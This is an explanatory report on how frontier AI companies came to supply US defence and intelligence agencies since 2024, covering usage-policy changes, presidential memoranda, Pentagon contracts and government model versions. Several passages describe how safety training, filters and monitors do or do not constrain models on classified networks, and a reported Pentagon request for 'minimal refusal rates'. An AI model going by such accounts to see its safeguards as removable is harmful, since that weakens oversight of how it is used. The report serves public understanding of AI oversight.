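# National security partnerships between frontier AI companies and governments since 2024

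## How AI companies and security agencies came to work together

In a national security AI partnership, a company that builds advanced AI models supplies them to armed forces and intelligence agencies through contracts, special model versions or early access to unreleased models. The main suppliers in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Most of these ties are recent. At the beginning of 2024, OpenAI still barred customers from using its models for military purposes, Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons was still in force, and the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) was only tentatively exploring uses for chatbots. By July 2025, all four companies held Pentagon contracts. Chinese AI companies also have ties with China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

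### Models, weights and limits

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) has nearly the same definition and uses public benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) to measure how close a model is to that level. Because these models are general-purpose, the same one can summarise intelligence reports, write software and look for security flaws in a computer network, so an agency that buys it for one of those jobs also gets the other capabilities.

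Training a model produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and train it further without asking the developer. For this reason the White House classed weights as "critical technical artifacts", meaning information that would make it much cheaper for an outsider to recreate or use the model's capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models closed and sell access to the models. Meta's Llama models are "open-weight", meaning that Meta publishes their weights for anyone to download.

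A company can limit what its model does in three ways. First, it can train the model to decline certain requests. The effects of this training stay in the weights when they are copied to another machine, although someone who holds the weights can try to train them away. Second, the company can run a safety stack around the model, made up of filters, classifiers that sort harmful requests from harmless ones, and monitoring. A safety stack has no effect on a machine where nobody runs it. Third, the company can set a usage policy, the contract terms that list what a customer may not use the model for. The policy works if the customer follows it, or if somebody notices a breach and is willing to act.

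How well each of these limits works depends on where the model runs. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, lists undisputed facts about Anthropic's model Claude. In the commercial product, safeguards detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. In Claude Gov, the version for national security users, a monitor records a risk score for each prompt but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The usage policy is "a purely contractual limit" there, because Anthropic can't enforce it by technical means or directly see how the Pentagon uses the model. Training is therefore the only limit that acts on the model itself.

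### What each side wants

On the public record, agencies mostly want help with more text and data than their staff can read. When Anthropic, Amazon and the data-analysis company Palantir announced a partnership in 2024, Palantir listed the uses as processing complex data, spotting patterns, reviewing documents and helping officials make decisions when time is short. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Nick Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that Oracle was using Llama to digest aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster, Lockheed Martin was using it to generate code, and Scale AI was adapting it for planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that by January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon also allowed offensive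 cyber operations. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) wanted "agentic" systems, which carry out a chain of tasks with little prompting, for warfighting, intelligence and office work. These lists come from announcements by sellers and buyers, who have reason to emphasize aircraft repair over targeting, so they probably understate the range of uses.

Agencies also want a supply of AI that nobody can cut off. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told them to buy from several vendors and to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that a mission depends on.

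The companies' most obvious motive is revenue. By October 2024 OpenAI was seeking military customers, according to *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024). The July 2025 contracts had a ceiling of $200 million for each company. Another motive is influence. OpenAI (2024) welcomed the 2024 memorandum on the day it came out and highlighted its passages on chips, electricity and data centres, all of which require government goodwill for an AI company.

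Political protection is harder to document, but Meta's case is suggestive. On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some affiliated with the PLA, had used a Llama model for military purposes. According to *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (Center for a New American Security, 2024), Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded by calling for a bill that could have effectively stopped American developers from releasing open-weight models. Within days Meta was offering Llama to the US military and arguing that American open models served the national interest. *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024) linked the offer to the dispute over open models at the time. Losing the government's favour can also harm a company. In February 2026 the administration ordered agencies to stop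 using Anthropic's products after a dispute over two usage restrictions.

Company leaders give a different reason, that democracies ought to have the best AI. They may well mean it, but their companies also benefit from the contracts, so readers can't tell from press releases whether they signed out of conviction or self-interest.

### OpenAI drops the word "military"

The older position dates to a 2018 dispute at Google over Project Maven, a programme under which the company had built AI to analyse drone footage for the US military. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition against it that April and dozens resigned in May. In June, Google published a set of AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".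 But in the same post it promised to keep working with the armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The version published that day told users not to harm themselves or others and still banned developing or using weapons, but it no longer mentioned "military and warfare", as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported two days later. The changelog entry for that date in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) mentions only clearer wording and more guidance for particular services, not the removal.

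An OpenAI spokesperson told The Intercept that the company wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and that the old wording had got in the way of discussing it. Critics thought the change went further. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, pointed out that a ban on weapons alone leaves room for the command systems and infrastructure that weapons depend on. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written a paper with OpenAI researchers, thought the company was shifting its test from safety to legality. Khlaaf argued that the old policy listed what OpenAI would not support, while the new one emphasized compliance with the law, which permits much of warfare. That reading has held up rather well, as the Pentagon made "any lawful use" its standard contract term for AI in January 2026.

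OpenAI has since gone from forbidding such work to approving it case by case. According to its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), the policy in force since 20 November 2026 includes the company's national security principles and requires approval for national security and law enforcement uses.

Anthropic wrote exceptions into its contracts with selected agencies rather than rewriting its general policy. Its *Expanding access to Claude for government*, published in June 2024, said the exceptions allowed legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, for example to combat human trafficking, uncover covert influence campaigns or warn of military activity. The rest of the policy, including its rule against disinformation campaigns, still applied to those agencies.

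### The October 2024 memorandum and its prohibited uses

The companies had so far moved on their own, but on 24 October 2024 President Biden signed the memorandum quoted above (NSM-25), which made it government policy to seek them out. Biden's premise was that the recent advances in AI had happened mostly outside government, and that private firms had the expertise and much of the computing power. The Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, had 30 days to form a working group on buying AI and 210 days to recommend changes to the purchasing rules, partly so that companies without experienced contracting staff could compete. The White House also made the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body, the main contact for developers willing to have their models tested before release.

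Limits on the agencies' own conduct came in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It covered AI inside national security systems, which are roughly the government computer systems used for intelligence, military and classified work. Agencies could not use AI there with the intent or purpose to:

- profile, target or track people solely because they exercised their legal rights, such as free speech or assembly;
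- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage someone over ethnicity, sex, religion, disability or a similar trait;
- infer a person's emotional state from data about them, without a lawful and justified reason such as the health of consenting staff;
- work out someone's religion, race, sexual orientation, political identity or the like from biometric data alone;
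- estimate civilian casualties and other collateral damage before a strike, unless the system had passed rigorous testing and trained staff oversaw the estimate;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration classification, including asylum;
- circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without a clear warning to the reader;
- remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

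Parts of this list are narrower than they look. The rules on speech and discrimination forbid only unlawful conduct, which agencies already had to avoid. The rule on tracking applies only when the exercise of a right is the sole ground for tracking someone, so it doesn't cover an agency that has any other ground. The bans on automated immigration decisions and on taking humans out of nuclear decisions restrict agencies more, because neither depends on another law. The list omits autonomous weapons, which the White House left to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.

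The document also set rules for "high-impact" uses that it did not prohibit, such as identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military or police action, or classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. Before such a use, an agency had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and arrange for human oversight. Its Chief AI Officer could waive any of these steps for up to a year, and renew the waiver, by finding in writing that the step would unacceptably impede critical operations. Each agency sent the president's national security adviser a yearly inventory of its high-impact uses, and the public would get a yearly count of waivers. Outsiders could not sue over a breach, because the White House wrote into the document that it created no enforceable rights.

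### Meta, Anthropic and Google

In early November 2024, Meta gave permission to use Llama to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril. Anyone could already download the weights, including researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army, so the decision changed who had Meta's permission and support more than who could use the model.

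On 7 November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced a partnership that put the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's AI platform, on Amazon's cloud, in an environment accredited at Impact Level 6. Impact Levels are the Pentagon's scale for the sensitivity of data on cloud systems, and level 6 covers classified data. Palantir called itself the first industry partner to bring Claude to classified environments. The arrangement also spared Anthropic a lot of paperwork. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) noted that firms already skilled at government contracting had a head start in this market. On 4 December, OpenAI and Anduril (2024) also announced a partnership. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it would help protect US military personnel.

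Google was the last to change its position. On 4 February 2025 it replaced its 2018 principles, removing the section on applications it would not pursue and leaving no specific exclusions for weapons or surveillance. Google's *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the change, described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead, with companies and governments working together on AI that "supports national security". Google still promised to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to check that benefits substantially outweigh risks. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) mentioned the change alongside the attendance of Google's chief executive at President Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier. Competition would explain the decision about as well as politics would, since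 three of Google's competitors had gone into defence work during the preceding year.

### What became of the memorandum

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, which "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, "and associated guidance". Trump did not name the companion framework, but it existed to carry out NSM-25, so its list of prohibited uses was probably rescinded too.

The White House replaced it with a shorter rule that bars agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". Use must also respect the Constitution and privacy law. The public text has no equivalent of the earlier bans on automated immigration decisions or on removing humans from nuclear decisions. Trump gave officials 90 days, until early September 2026, to write a new governance policy for AI in national security systems, a revised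 Directive 3000.09 and a classified annex. These documents may contain some of the detail.

Readers of NSPM-11 disagree about whether it loosens or tightens control over AI. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, calls the memorandum's language on rights "lip service". *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) argues that the memorandum and an executive order issued the same week marked a more cautious, "custodial" stance after a period of relatively little government control over AI firms. Both can be right, because Klare is writing about the government's control over the companies, which tightened, and EPIC is writing about the rules that bind the government, which became looser, judging by the public text.

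### Concentration and oversight

In June 2026 the White House seemed to think security agencies were behind on AI. In NSPM-11, it told them to speed up purchasing to close "the capability gap" between the public's AI and that of national security staff. If so, the contracts may only be letting agencies catch up with what any paying customer has, rather than giving the executive and its security agencies the most capable AI. The worry is about going beyond that to exclusive access, where a small group can use much more capable AI than others can. Early access to unreleased models is one way this could happen.

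Under NSPM-11, the commanders and agency heads who use AI are also accountable for its lawful use. The companies don't offer to act as overseers instead. OpenAI, for example, writes in its national security principles that it is neither elected nor an oversight body. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* also doubts that existing overseers can cope, describing traditional review as "nearly impossible" when small teams with paper-era methods face systems that run at machine speed. Outside the executive branch, that leaves Congress, the courts and the suppliers to find out what agencies do with these models or stop it, and suppliers are limited to what they can still see or refuse once a model is on a government network.

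## Defence contracts: what was bought, from whom and for how much

The Pentagon's mid-2025 contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are prototype "other transaction" agreements. Such agreements fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rules for ordinary US government purchases, so officials and the supplier write most of the terms.

### How an other transaction agreement works

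In 1989 Congress first gave DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, the authority to use other transaction agreements. It later extended that authority to the whole department, and from research to prototypes and production. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, explains their appeal. Companies that don't usually sell to the military disliked its intellectual property terms, the time it took to award a contract and the special accounting system they had to set up. Under an other transaction agreement, the two sides negotiate terms from a "blank sheet of paper". The Pentagon committed $1.8 billion this way in fiscal year 2016 and over $18 billion in fiscal year 2024. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department's components to use these agreements by default for much of their software.

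"Prototype" is a broad term in the statute, which PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects* reproduces. The term includes a "pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes", so a company can deliver a prototype by adapting a model it already sells.

*The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), describes what the government gives up. Suppliers don't have to certify their costs and prices, a duty Congress created in 1962 after defence firms overcharged the government. The laws that promote competition in contracting don't apply either, and suppliers have more room to keep the rights to technology the government paid them to develop. Officials must still use competition as far as practicable, procurement ethics rules still apply, and an agreement worth more than $5 million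 normally has to give GAO access to the supplier's records. The missing price data probably matters little while the sums are small and several companies sell similar models, but it would matter more if the Pentagon came to rely on one company.

For a supplier, the main benefit of a prototype agreement is the chance of a production contract afterwards. The Pentagon can award one without a new competition if it chose the participants competitively and decides that they completed the prototype successfully. "Production" includes sustaining a product for continued or expanded use, which for software may just mean running it for more people. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012* and *HQ08832590014*, the procurement records for the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements, list both as competed, so both companies seem to have met the first condition.

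The production contract can be the same kind of agreement as the prototype's or an ordinary contract under the usual rules. GAO looked at 18 weapon systems that had used prototype agreements and found that officials planned to switch ten of them to ordinary contracts for production. Officials said ordinary contracts let them see suppliers' costs more clearly and lowered the risk of overpaying. But the Pentagon doesn't systematically track the ordinary contracts that follow prototypes, so it can't tell how often prototype agreements lead to production.

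The approval an agreement needs depends on its size. For a prototype expected to cost between $100 million and $500 million, including options, the head of the contracting activity (the buying organisation) must determine in writing that the legal conditions are met and that this type of agreement is essential to the project's success. The Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees 30 days in advance only if the expected cost exceeds $500 million. The four AI agreements have a combined ceiling of $800 million, but each has a ceiling of $200 million and so falls in the lower band.

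According to the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* (2023), approval in that band had to come from the agency's senior procurement executive. Congress moved the decision to a lower level in 2024. The CDAO was the contracting activity for all four agreements, so someone inside the office that wanted them could approve them. Officials must tell the committees about a follow-on production contract above $100 million, but only at the time they use the authority.

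### Ceilings of $200 million, commitments of $2 million

The CDAO signed with OpenAI a month before the others. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists the agreement at $200 million, which is the most the government can spend under it, not an amount it promises to spend. The CDAO obligated, or legally committed, $1,999,998 at the time of award. On the same day, OpenAI (2025) launched "OpenAI for Government", which brought its existing public-sector work together.

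The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists identical figures for Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco. AIQ Phase is almost certainly the entity through which xAI signed, because the CDAO named xAI as the fourth company that day.

The suppliers mentioned the ceiling. Anthropic announced a two-year agreement "with a $200 million ceiling". *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025) uses the word "ceiling" in its first paragraph but not in its headline. News reports often omitted it, so many readers probably thought the Pentagon had paid $800 million for AI.

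A contract's ceiling can be far higher than what the government ends up spending. The Army had earlier given Microsoft a ten-year production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets. The headsets had technical problems, and the Army cut back the programme and the value of the award. By 2023 the programme had cost around $1.5 billion, according to Toh and Ayoub.

The AI agreements have used even less of their ceilings, at least on the public record. At the end of March 2026, HigherGov listed $1,999,999 in obligations to OpenAI, one dollar more than at signing, and the end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027. By then OpenAI had also signed an amendment allowing the military to use its models on classified networks, which apparently brought almost no new money under this agreement. Because the amendment changed the prototype agreement, it may not have triggered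 the follow-on step, with its notice to Congress. Anthropic's record, last updated in August 2025, still listed the original $1,999,998.

OpenAI's largest public payment from the federal government came from US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks. In October 2025 the command signed a one-year agreement with OpenAI for "AI platform training" and immediately obligated the full $3.5 million, according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, partly blames the disclosure rules for the fact that hardly anyone noticed for months. USASpending.gov, the government's main public spending website, doesn't include other transaction agreements, and in late February 2026 the database that did include them began redirecting visitors to a site that requires an account.

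Total defence spending on AI is likely to be higher than the public figure, though outsiders can't tell by how much. Claude reached classified networks through Palantir and Amazon, so some of what the Pentagon paid for it is probably included in those companies' contracts. Defence bodies with intelligence missions can also keep their AI spending classified.

| Arrangement | Date | Ceiling | Obligated, on the public record |
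|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and the CDAO | 16 June 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,999 (March 2026) |
| Anthropic and the CDAO | 14 July 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 (August 2025) |
| Google and the CDAO | 14 July 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 (at award) |
| xAI (as AIQ Phase) and the CDAO | 14 July 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 (at award) |
| OpenAI and Cyber Command | 16 October 2025 | $3.5 million | $3.5 million |
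| Eight companies, classified networks | 1 May 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

### What the companies agreed to do

The Pentagon's award notices describe the work in one sentence, as prototypes of frontier AI for "warfighting and enterprise domains". More detail emerged in 2026, when The Intercept and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology obtained over 400 pages of contract paperwork through a freedom of information lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* is the main account of these documents, and it discloses that The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright.

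All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to automated decision-making and warfighting. Each agreement also provides for exchanging information.

Under that provision, the Pentagon could give the companies benchmark datasets for military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, and comment on its AI strategy. Google also agreed to give briefings on adversaries' AI tactics and seminars on responsible AI. The briefings would take place in classified and unclassified settings. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies would also join military staff in tabletop exercises simulating real-world situations.

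The benchmarks could have the most direct effect on the models, because a developer that knows which tasks a customer will test can train for them. The Pentagon hoped for "iterative refinement" of frontier models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. It's unclear whether any improvements would stay in government versions or also reach the companies' ordinary products.

The exchange also gives suppliers a say in what the military wants from AI before it buys more. Another such channel opened in 2025, when the Army Reserve commissioned executives from OpenAI, Meta, Palantir and Thinking Machines Lab as lieutenant colonels to help guide the Army's AI strategy. The Army says they will have no part in its contracts with private companies, but Toh and Ayoub think their advice could still increase the use of their employers' products.

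The companies also agreed to "risk forecasting", which means predicting the dangers of their own future models. According to the contracts, AI developers know what is coming next and can help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. Khlaaf thinks the companies have so far offered little evidence for their forecasts and favoured risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race, and would rather rely on independent assessments. The contracts' reasoning has some merit, since nobody outside a company has seen its next model. But a company also has a reason to play down a danger that might lose it the sale, so the forecasts would be much more useful if somebody independent checked them.

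Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, thinks the documents cast doubt on the "red lines" that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, because both companies had already signed contracts that mention autonomous systems. This inference seems hasty, since an autonomous system can be an unarmed vehicle or a piece of software, and a company can help with one while refusing to let its model choose targets.

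Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* describes a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for voice-controlled drone swarms. OpenAI is part of a team led by the software company Applied Intuition, and OpenAI's models would turn spoken commands into digital instructions. OpenAI says this complies with its usage policy. xAI is competing separately.

The Pentagon blacked out much of the paperwork. Later versions of the contracts add deliverables, but the Pentagon withheld their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also withheld the full text of two sections in OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026, one on testing and refining "mission models" and one headed "System Oversight". Under the unredacted text, OpenAI will embed engineers with the military, and they may work in combatant commands, the headquarters that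 run US operations in each region. The Intercept found no oversight section in the documents for Google or xAI, but this is weak evidence that those companies' contracts lack one, because the Pentagon hadn't yet released their classified-network agreements.

It is also uncertain which of the released pages are final. One document asks for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say it was a draft, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), although the request for the documents had excluded drafts and a government lawyer at first confirmed that it was the signed version. If it was a draft, other released documents may be drafts too.

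### Eight companies for the classified networks

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models for unclassified work. By May 2026 more than 1.3 million people had used it. When GenAI.mil opened, Anthropic was the only one of the four companies whose models were part of classified work, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*.

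The Pentagon widened the choice after it fell out with Anthropic. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements for "lawful operational use" of AI on classified networks with these companies:

- OpenAI and Google, which already held prototype agreements;
- SpaceX, which now owns xAI;
- Reflection, a newer AI company backed by the chipmaker NVIDIA;
- NVIDIA itself;
- Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, which run large cloud services.

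Oracle joined a few hours after the first announcement. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for data classified as secret, and systems with even more sensitive data, which officials loosely call Impact Level 7.

These agreements were less settled than the announcement suggested. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that, according to a Pentagon spokesperson, some companies were already on contract and others were still working out the details. The Pentagon didn't say when the models would be available or what it would pay, if anything. It also didn't answer when DefenseScoop asked whether all eight were authorised to run on classified networks. The list is better evidence of which companies were willing to supply the Pentagon than of what soldiers and analysts could use that month.

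Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department had learned that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". He wanted a mix of open-source models, proprietary models and infrastructure companies. Open models reduce that reliance because a company can't withdraw a model whose weights the buyer already holds. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology who used to advise the Pentagon, called the expansion "long overdue". She expects a lot of the benefit to come from dull work such as filling in forms and formatting talking points, and thinks staff who can compare several models will learn their weaknesses faster.

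### Claude for a dollar

Civilian agencies have paid even less. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the federal government, announced another in a series of "OneGov" deals, under which Anthropic would offer Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government to all three branches for $1 (GSA, 2025).

We can't judge the product's value from that price. Anthropic presumably hoped that officials would get used to Claude and that agencies would pay a normal price later, and it may also have wanted goodwill. The offer extended to Congress and the courts, so at least some of the people responsible for checking the executive could use the same commercial tools. It did not include the classified versions or the Pentagon's briefings.

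### Which side depends on the other

OpenAI's agreement has a ceiling of $200 million, or $100 million a year if spread evenly over two years. The Express Tribune (2025) reported that the company had annualised revenue of $10 billion in June 2025, so the full ceiling would have added about 1%. According to public records, the CDAO and Cyber Command have obligated about $5.5 million to OpenAI between them, equal to about five hours of revenue at the June 2025 rate.

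The contract was also small relative to Anthropic's revenue. The company's projected yearly revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $19 billion in March 2026, according to Poulson, who cites the Financial Times. If the contract had paid the full $100 million a year, that would have been about 1% of the first figure and 0.5% of the second. The increase came while Anthropic was fighting with the Pentagon, which suggests that it could afford to lose the contract, but a few weeks of figures are not enough to judge the effect of a longer exclusion.

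The sums are also tiny for the Pentagon. If it reached the ceiling on all four contracts, it would spend $400 million a year, or 0.04% of its $1 trillion budget for fiscal year 2026.

The companies might still value the contracts for the larger business they could lead to. Toh and Ayoub found that Palantir's yearly defence revenue rose from $15 million in 2011 to $903 million in 2025, and that Anduril's rose from $27 million in 2019 to $912 million. Google already shares a military cloud contract worth up to $9 billion with Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, so its stake in the Pentagon's business is larger than the AI agreement suggests. If OpenAI earned as much from defence as Palantir did in 2025, that would equal about 9% of OpenAI's annualised revenue in June 2025. That would be a significant share, but it is far more than the Pentagon has committed to OpenAI so far.

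The sums now involved are too small for the Pentagon to gain much leverage over OpenAI or Anthropic by offering or withholding payment. It needs their product more than they need its money, because the most capable models come from private companies. Signing up eight suppliers makes it less dependent on any one of them, but it still depends on the industry as a whole. The government has stronger leverage through its power over chips, electricity, data centres and which suppliers the rest of the government may use. To a company deciding whether to accept the Pentagon's terms, those are worth far more than $100 million a year.

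## Models built for government users

The name of a government AI product doesn't show whether it is the public model on a more secure server or a retrained version. Government versions can differ from public ones in where they run, what their developers trained them to refuse, and who monitors their use. Those that agencies use for unclassified work seem to differ mainly in where they run. Anthropic's Claude Gov, which runs on classified networks, differs in all three ways.

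### ChatGPT Gov and the products on GenAI.mil

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov in 2025. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes it as a customised ChatGPT that has extra controls for administrators and runs in Microsoft's Azure cloud, including Azure Government, the part reserved for public bodies. These changes affect hosting and account management and don't require a different model.

The Pentagon launched its GenAI.mil portal in December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government as the only model family. On 31 August 2026 it added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Grok for Government comes from Starshield AI, which shares its name with SpaceX's line of government services. All three products are cleared for Impact Level 5, the highest level for unclassified data.

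More than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors can use the portal. Almost 1.7 million, a little over half of those eligible, had done so by the start of July, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). That count may include people who logged in only once, so it is a poor measure of how much the Pentagon relies on these models.

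Most of the advertised work is clerical. ChatGPT Mil offers chat, file uploads, shared projects and custom GPTs, which are copies of the chatbot set up for one repeated task, such as filling in travel forms. The Pentagon recommends it for planning, policy, logistics and administration, and promises "immediate productivity gains" from Grok for Government, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'*. Officials have also boasted of using the portal to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). Lawmakers rely on those reports to supervise the Pentagon, so an unnoticed error in one could mislead them.

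It is unclear whether these products refuse fewer requests than the public ones. Built In reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift their guardrails for government users in unclassified settings, while Anthropic had not. But "guardrails" can mean contract terms, filters or the model's training. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that it was "unwilling to remove key technical safeguards" for national security work. Both statements could be true if the companies dropped contract terms but didn't change the models, although neither source confirms this.

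The Pentagon had planned to put Claude on the portal too. In autumn 2025 it told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions first. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the plan collapsed.

### Claude Gov

Anthropic announced Claude Gov on 5 June 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). By then the Pentagon had been using it for about three months through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's chief executive said in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company was the first frontier developer to supply custom models to national security customers. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cited a person familiar with the product who said it could work in top secret environments.

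Anthropic said in its announcement that it had built the models using feedback from agencies. It said they were better at understanding intelligence and defence documents, handling languages and dialects that matter to national security, and interpreting cybersecurity data, and that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information".

That change has a sensible reason. When someone pastes a document marked secret into a public chatbot, the model can't distinguish an authorised analyst from a person with a leaked file, so caution is reasonable. On a classified network, the government has already vetted everyone who can log in, and analysts can't do their jobs with a model that refuses to process classified text. Anthropic's wording covers only classified information, and the company gave no refusal rates for any subject, so the public can't tell whether Claude Gov also refuses less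 when a user asks about other subjects, such as explosives.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, by January 2026 the Pentagon's version of Anthropic's usage policy also had fewer restrictions than the commercial version and allowed some intelligence collection. It had always included the two bans that Anthropic refused to drop.

Monitoring differs most, since Claude Gov's monitor only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. The scores could still help, for example, an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog) investigate a complaint months later. The court's order doesn't specify who can read them or whether anyone does.

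Anthropic also can't see the prompts. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Claude in its bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. According to The Intercept, when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know.

Claude Gov's refusal behavior doesn't change after Anthropic delivers the model. Anthropic can't patch a deployed model like ordinary software, so if Claude Gov refuses too much or too little, users have to wait for Anthropic to train a new model to replace it.

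### OpenAI's filters on classified networks

OpenAI described a different arrangement for its own classified work in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company said it would run its safety stack in the classified cloud, with full discretion over its contents, update the classifiers itself and keep security-cleared employees involved. It also said it would not supply "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. OpenAI believes this will let it verify for itself that the Pentagon stays within three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions.

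OpenAI also wrote that other labs had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" and relied mainly on usage policies. Claude Gov fits part of that description, but it still has safety training. Amodei reportedly called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in a memo to Anthropic's staff. Both were writing about a direct competitor in the same few days, so neither is a reliable source about the other.

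If OpenAI's account is accurate, the company can see and stop more than Anthropic can. Outsiders can't check this. OpenAI had published only snippets of the contract by March 2026, as The Intercept (2026) complained, and the Pentagon has since withheld the whole section on system oversight. Even a good classifier would have trouble detecting violations of some of the limits. It could flag a request to compile files on protesters, but it couldn't tell from a prompt whether an agency had obtained phone records lawfully.

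| Version | Where it runs | What it refuses | What is monitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | Classified networks, through partners' platforms | Less than commercial Claude on classified information; no rates published | Risk scores that Anthropic can't see; no power to intervene |
| ChatGPT Gov | Microsoft Azure and Azure Government | No known difference | Controls for the agency's administrators |
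| ChatGPT Mil | GenAI.mil, Impact Level 5 | Unclear | No public detail |
| OpenAI's classified models | Classified cloud | Disputed | Classifiers that OpenAI says it runs and updates |
| Gemini for Government | GenAI.mil, Impact Level 5 | Unclear | No public detail |
| Grok for Government | GenAI.mil, Impact Level 5 | Unclear | No public detail |

### The prompts Claude refused at the CDC

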